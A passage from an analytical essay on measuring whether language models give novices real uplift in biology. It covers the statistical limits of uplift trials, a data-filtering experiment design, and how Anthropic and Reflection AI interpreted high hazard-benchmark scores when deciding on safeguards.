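| World-Class Biology (per cent) | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| Average mark for users' plans | 0.4 | 6.6 |

With only two models, Kimi K3 and Beam, no regression could separate the effects of general ability, hazard knowledge and refusals. The two tests of broader biology seemed to predict which model would help more, while the two closest to hazardous work did not. But 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1. Beam also refused 64.6% of a set of dangerous biology requests, compared with no more than 35.9% for Kimi K3.

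Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show this, because it had no group working without a model. The many zeros may also mean the task was too hard for modest help to show up in the results.

A proper regression would require a very large study. Even if researchers could measure each model's uplift perfectly, they would need more than 70 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the gain of 0.064 in the earlier example. In practice, a success rate near 69% among 77 people has a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points. If models' true success rates had a standard deviation of five points, more than half of the measured variation would be noise. Researchers would then need about 200 models and 15,000 participants.

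METR says that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, that most of the costs are fixed, and that including another model is straightforward. Trials could therefore reasonably include several models, but not 200.

Data filtering allows a much smaller experiment. A developer could train two versions of a strong model, one without documents on a specialised subject, and check that their general scores match. Researchers would then randomly assign novices to use one version for harmless laboratory work on that subject. Because the two versions would have the same general ability, a difference in the novices' success would show that the specialised knowledge behind the hazard score matters in practice. Each group would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 55% and 69%. Both groups should have internet access, as real users would.

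### What can a safety report conclude from a high score?

Developers have drawn different conclusions from high scores. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out. Reflection AI's Beam scored 30.9 points above experts on VCT's text-only questions, yet the company rated the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", which it uses when a model causes no material change.

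The two companies applied different standards. Anthropic's decision depended on whether it could rule out a danger from its own model, while Reflection AI compared Beam with other open-weight models. By Reflection AI's standard, a high score is no cause for concern if other available models score as high.

This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam would not remove the other models. But over many releases, each developer could publish a model slightly better than the last and call the difference immaterial, while the total help available grew a great deal. The mistake would also be hard to undo, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. METR similarly recommends its proposed regular trials only where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

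Reflection AI notes that neither MBCT nor VCT shows whether a model would improve a user's experiments. In a passage that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in its evaluations translates into real-world uplift, and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill.

Sceptics argue that the real obstacles are hands-on skill and access to equipped laboratories, which written tests hardly measure. Ho and Berg partly agree, concluding that existing evaluations are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it above other obstacles. They still think Anthropic's precautions were largely justified.

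These views are compatible because leaving out necessary safeguards could do far more harm than adopting unnecessary ones. If a disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as the safeguards, and the safeguards would certainly prevent it, they are worth having whenever its probability exceeds one in a thousand. A test score can leave that probability very uncertain without bringing it below this threshold. But this argument requires very little of a hazard test, since a high score on general science would justify the same precaution if it left the danger equally hard to rule out.

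Zhang and colleagues conclude more firmly that developers and governments must either show that models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or put much stronger safeguards in place. Their results show that models help novices with written and computer-based tasks, but they acknowledge that the effect in a physical laboratory is still an open question.

The laboratory trial does not prove that the models are safe. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should set a limit in advance and show that uplift falls below it, because a non-significant result is not enough. They give a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues' interval ends at 2.62, so for the typical task it excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. It also describes average novices using a particular set of models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case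 estimate.

The METR post calls the trial's result informative, partly because it surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions and led several people to lower their risk estimates. But the post also says that such trials may understate what people could do with more practice or better tools, and that developers should prepare safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

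Incremental validity matters most when a model has high general scores and a low hazard score, which is what a developer hopes to achieve by filtering. Whether the low score predicts less practical help depends on *c*, the weight of the hazard score in the second regression. If *c* is large, people will get less help from the filtered model than from other models of the same general ability. If *c* is close to zero, they will get about as much help, and the developer would be wrong to relax other safeguards because of the low score.
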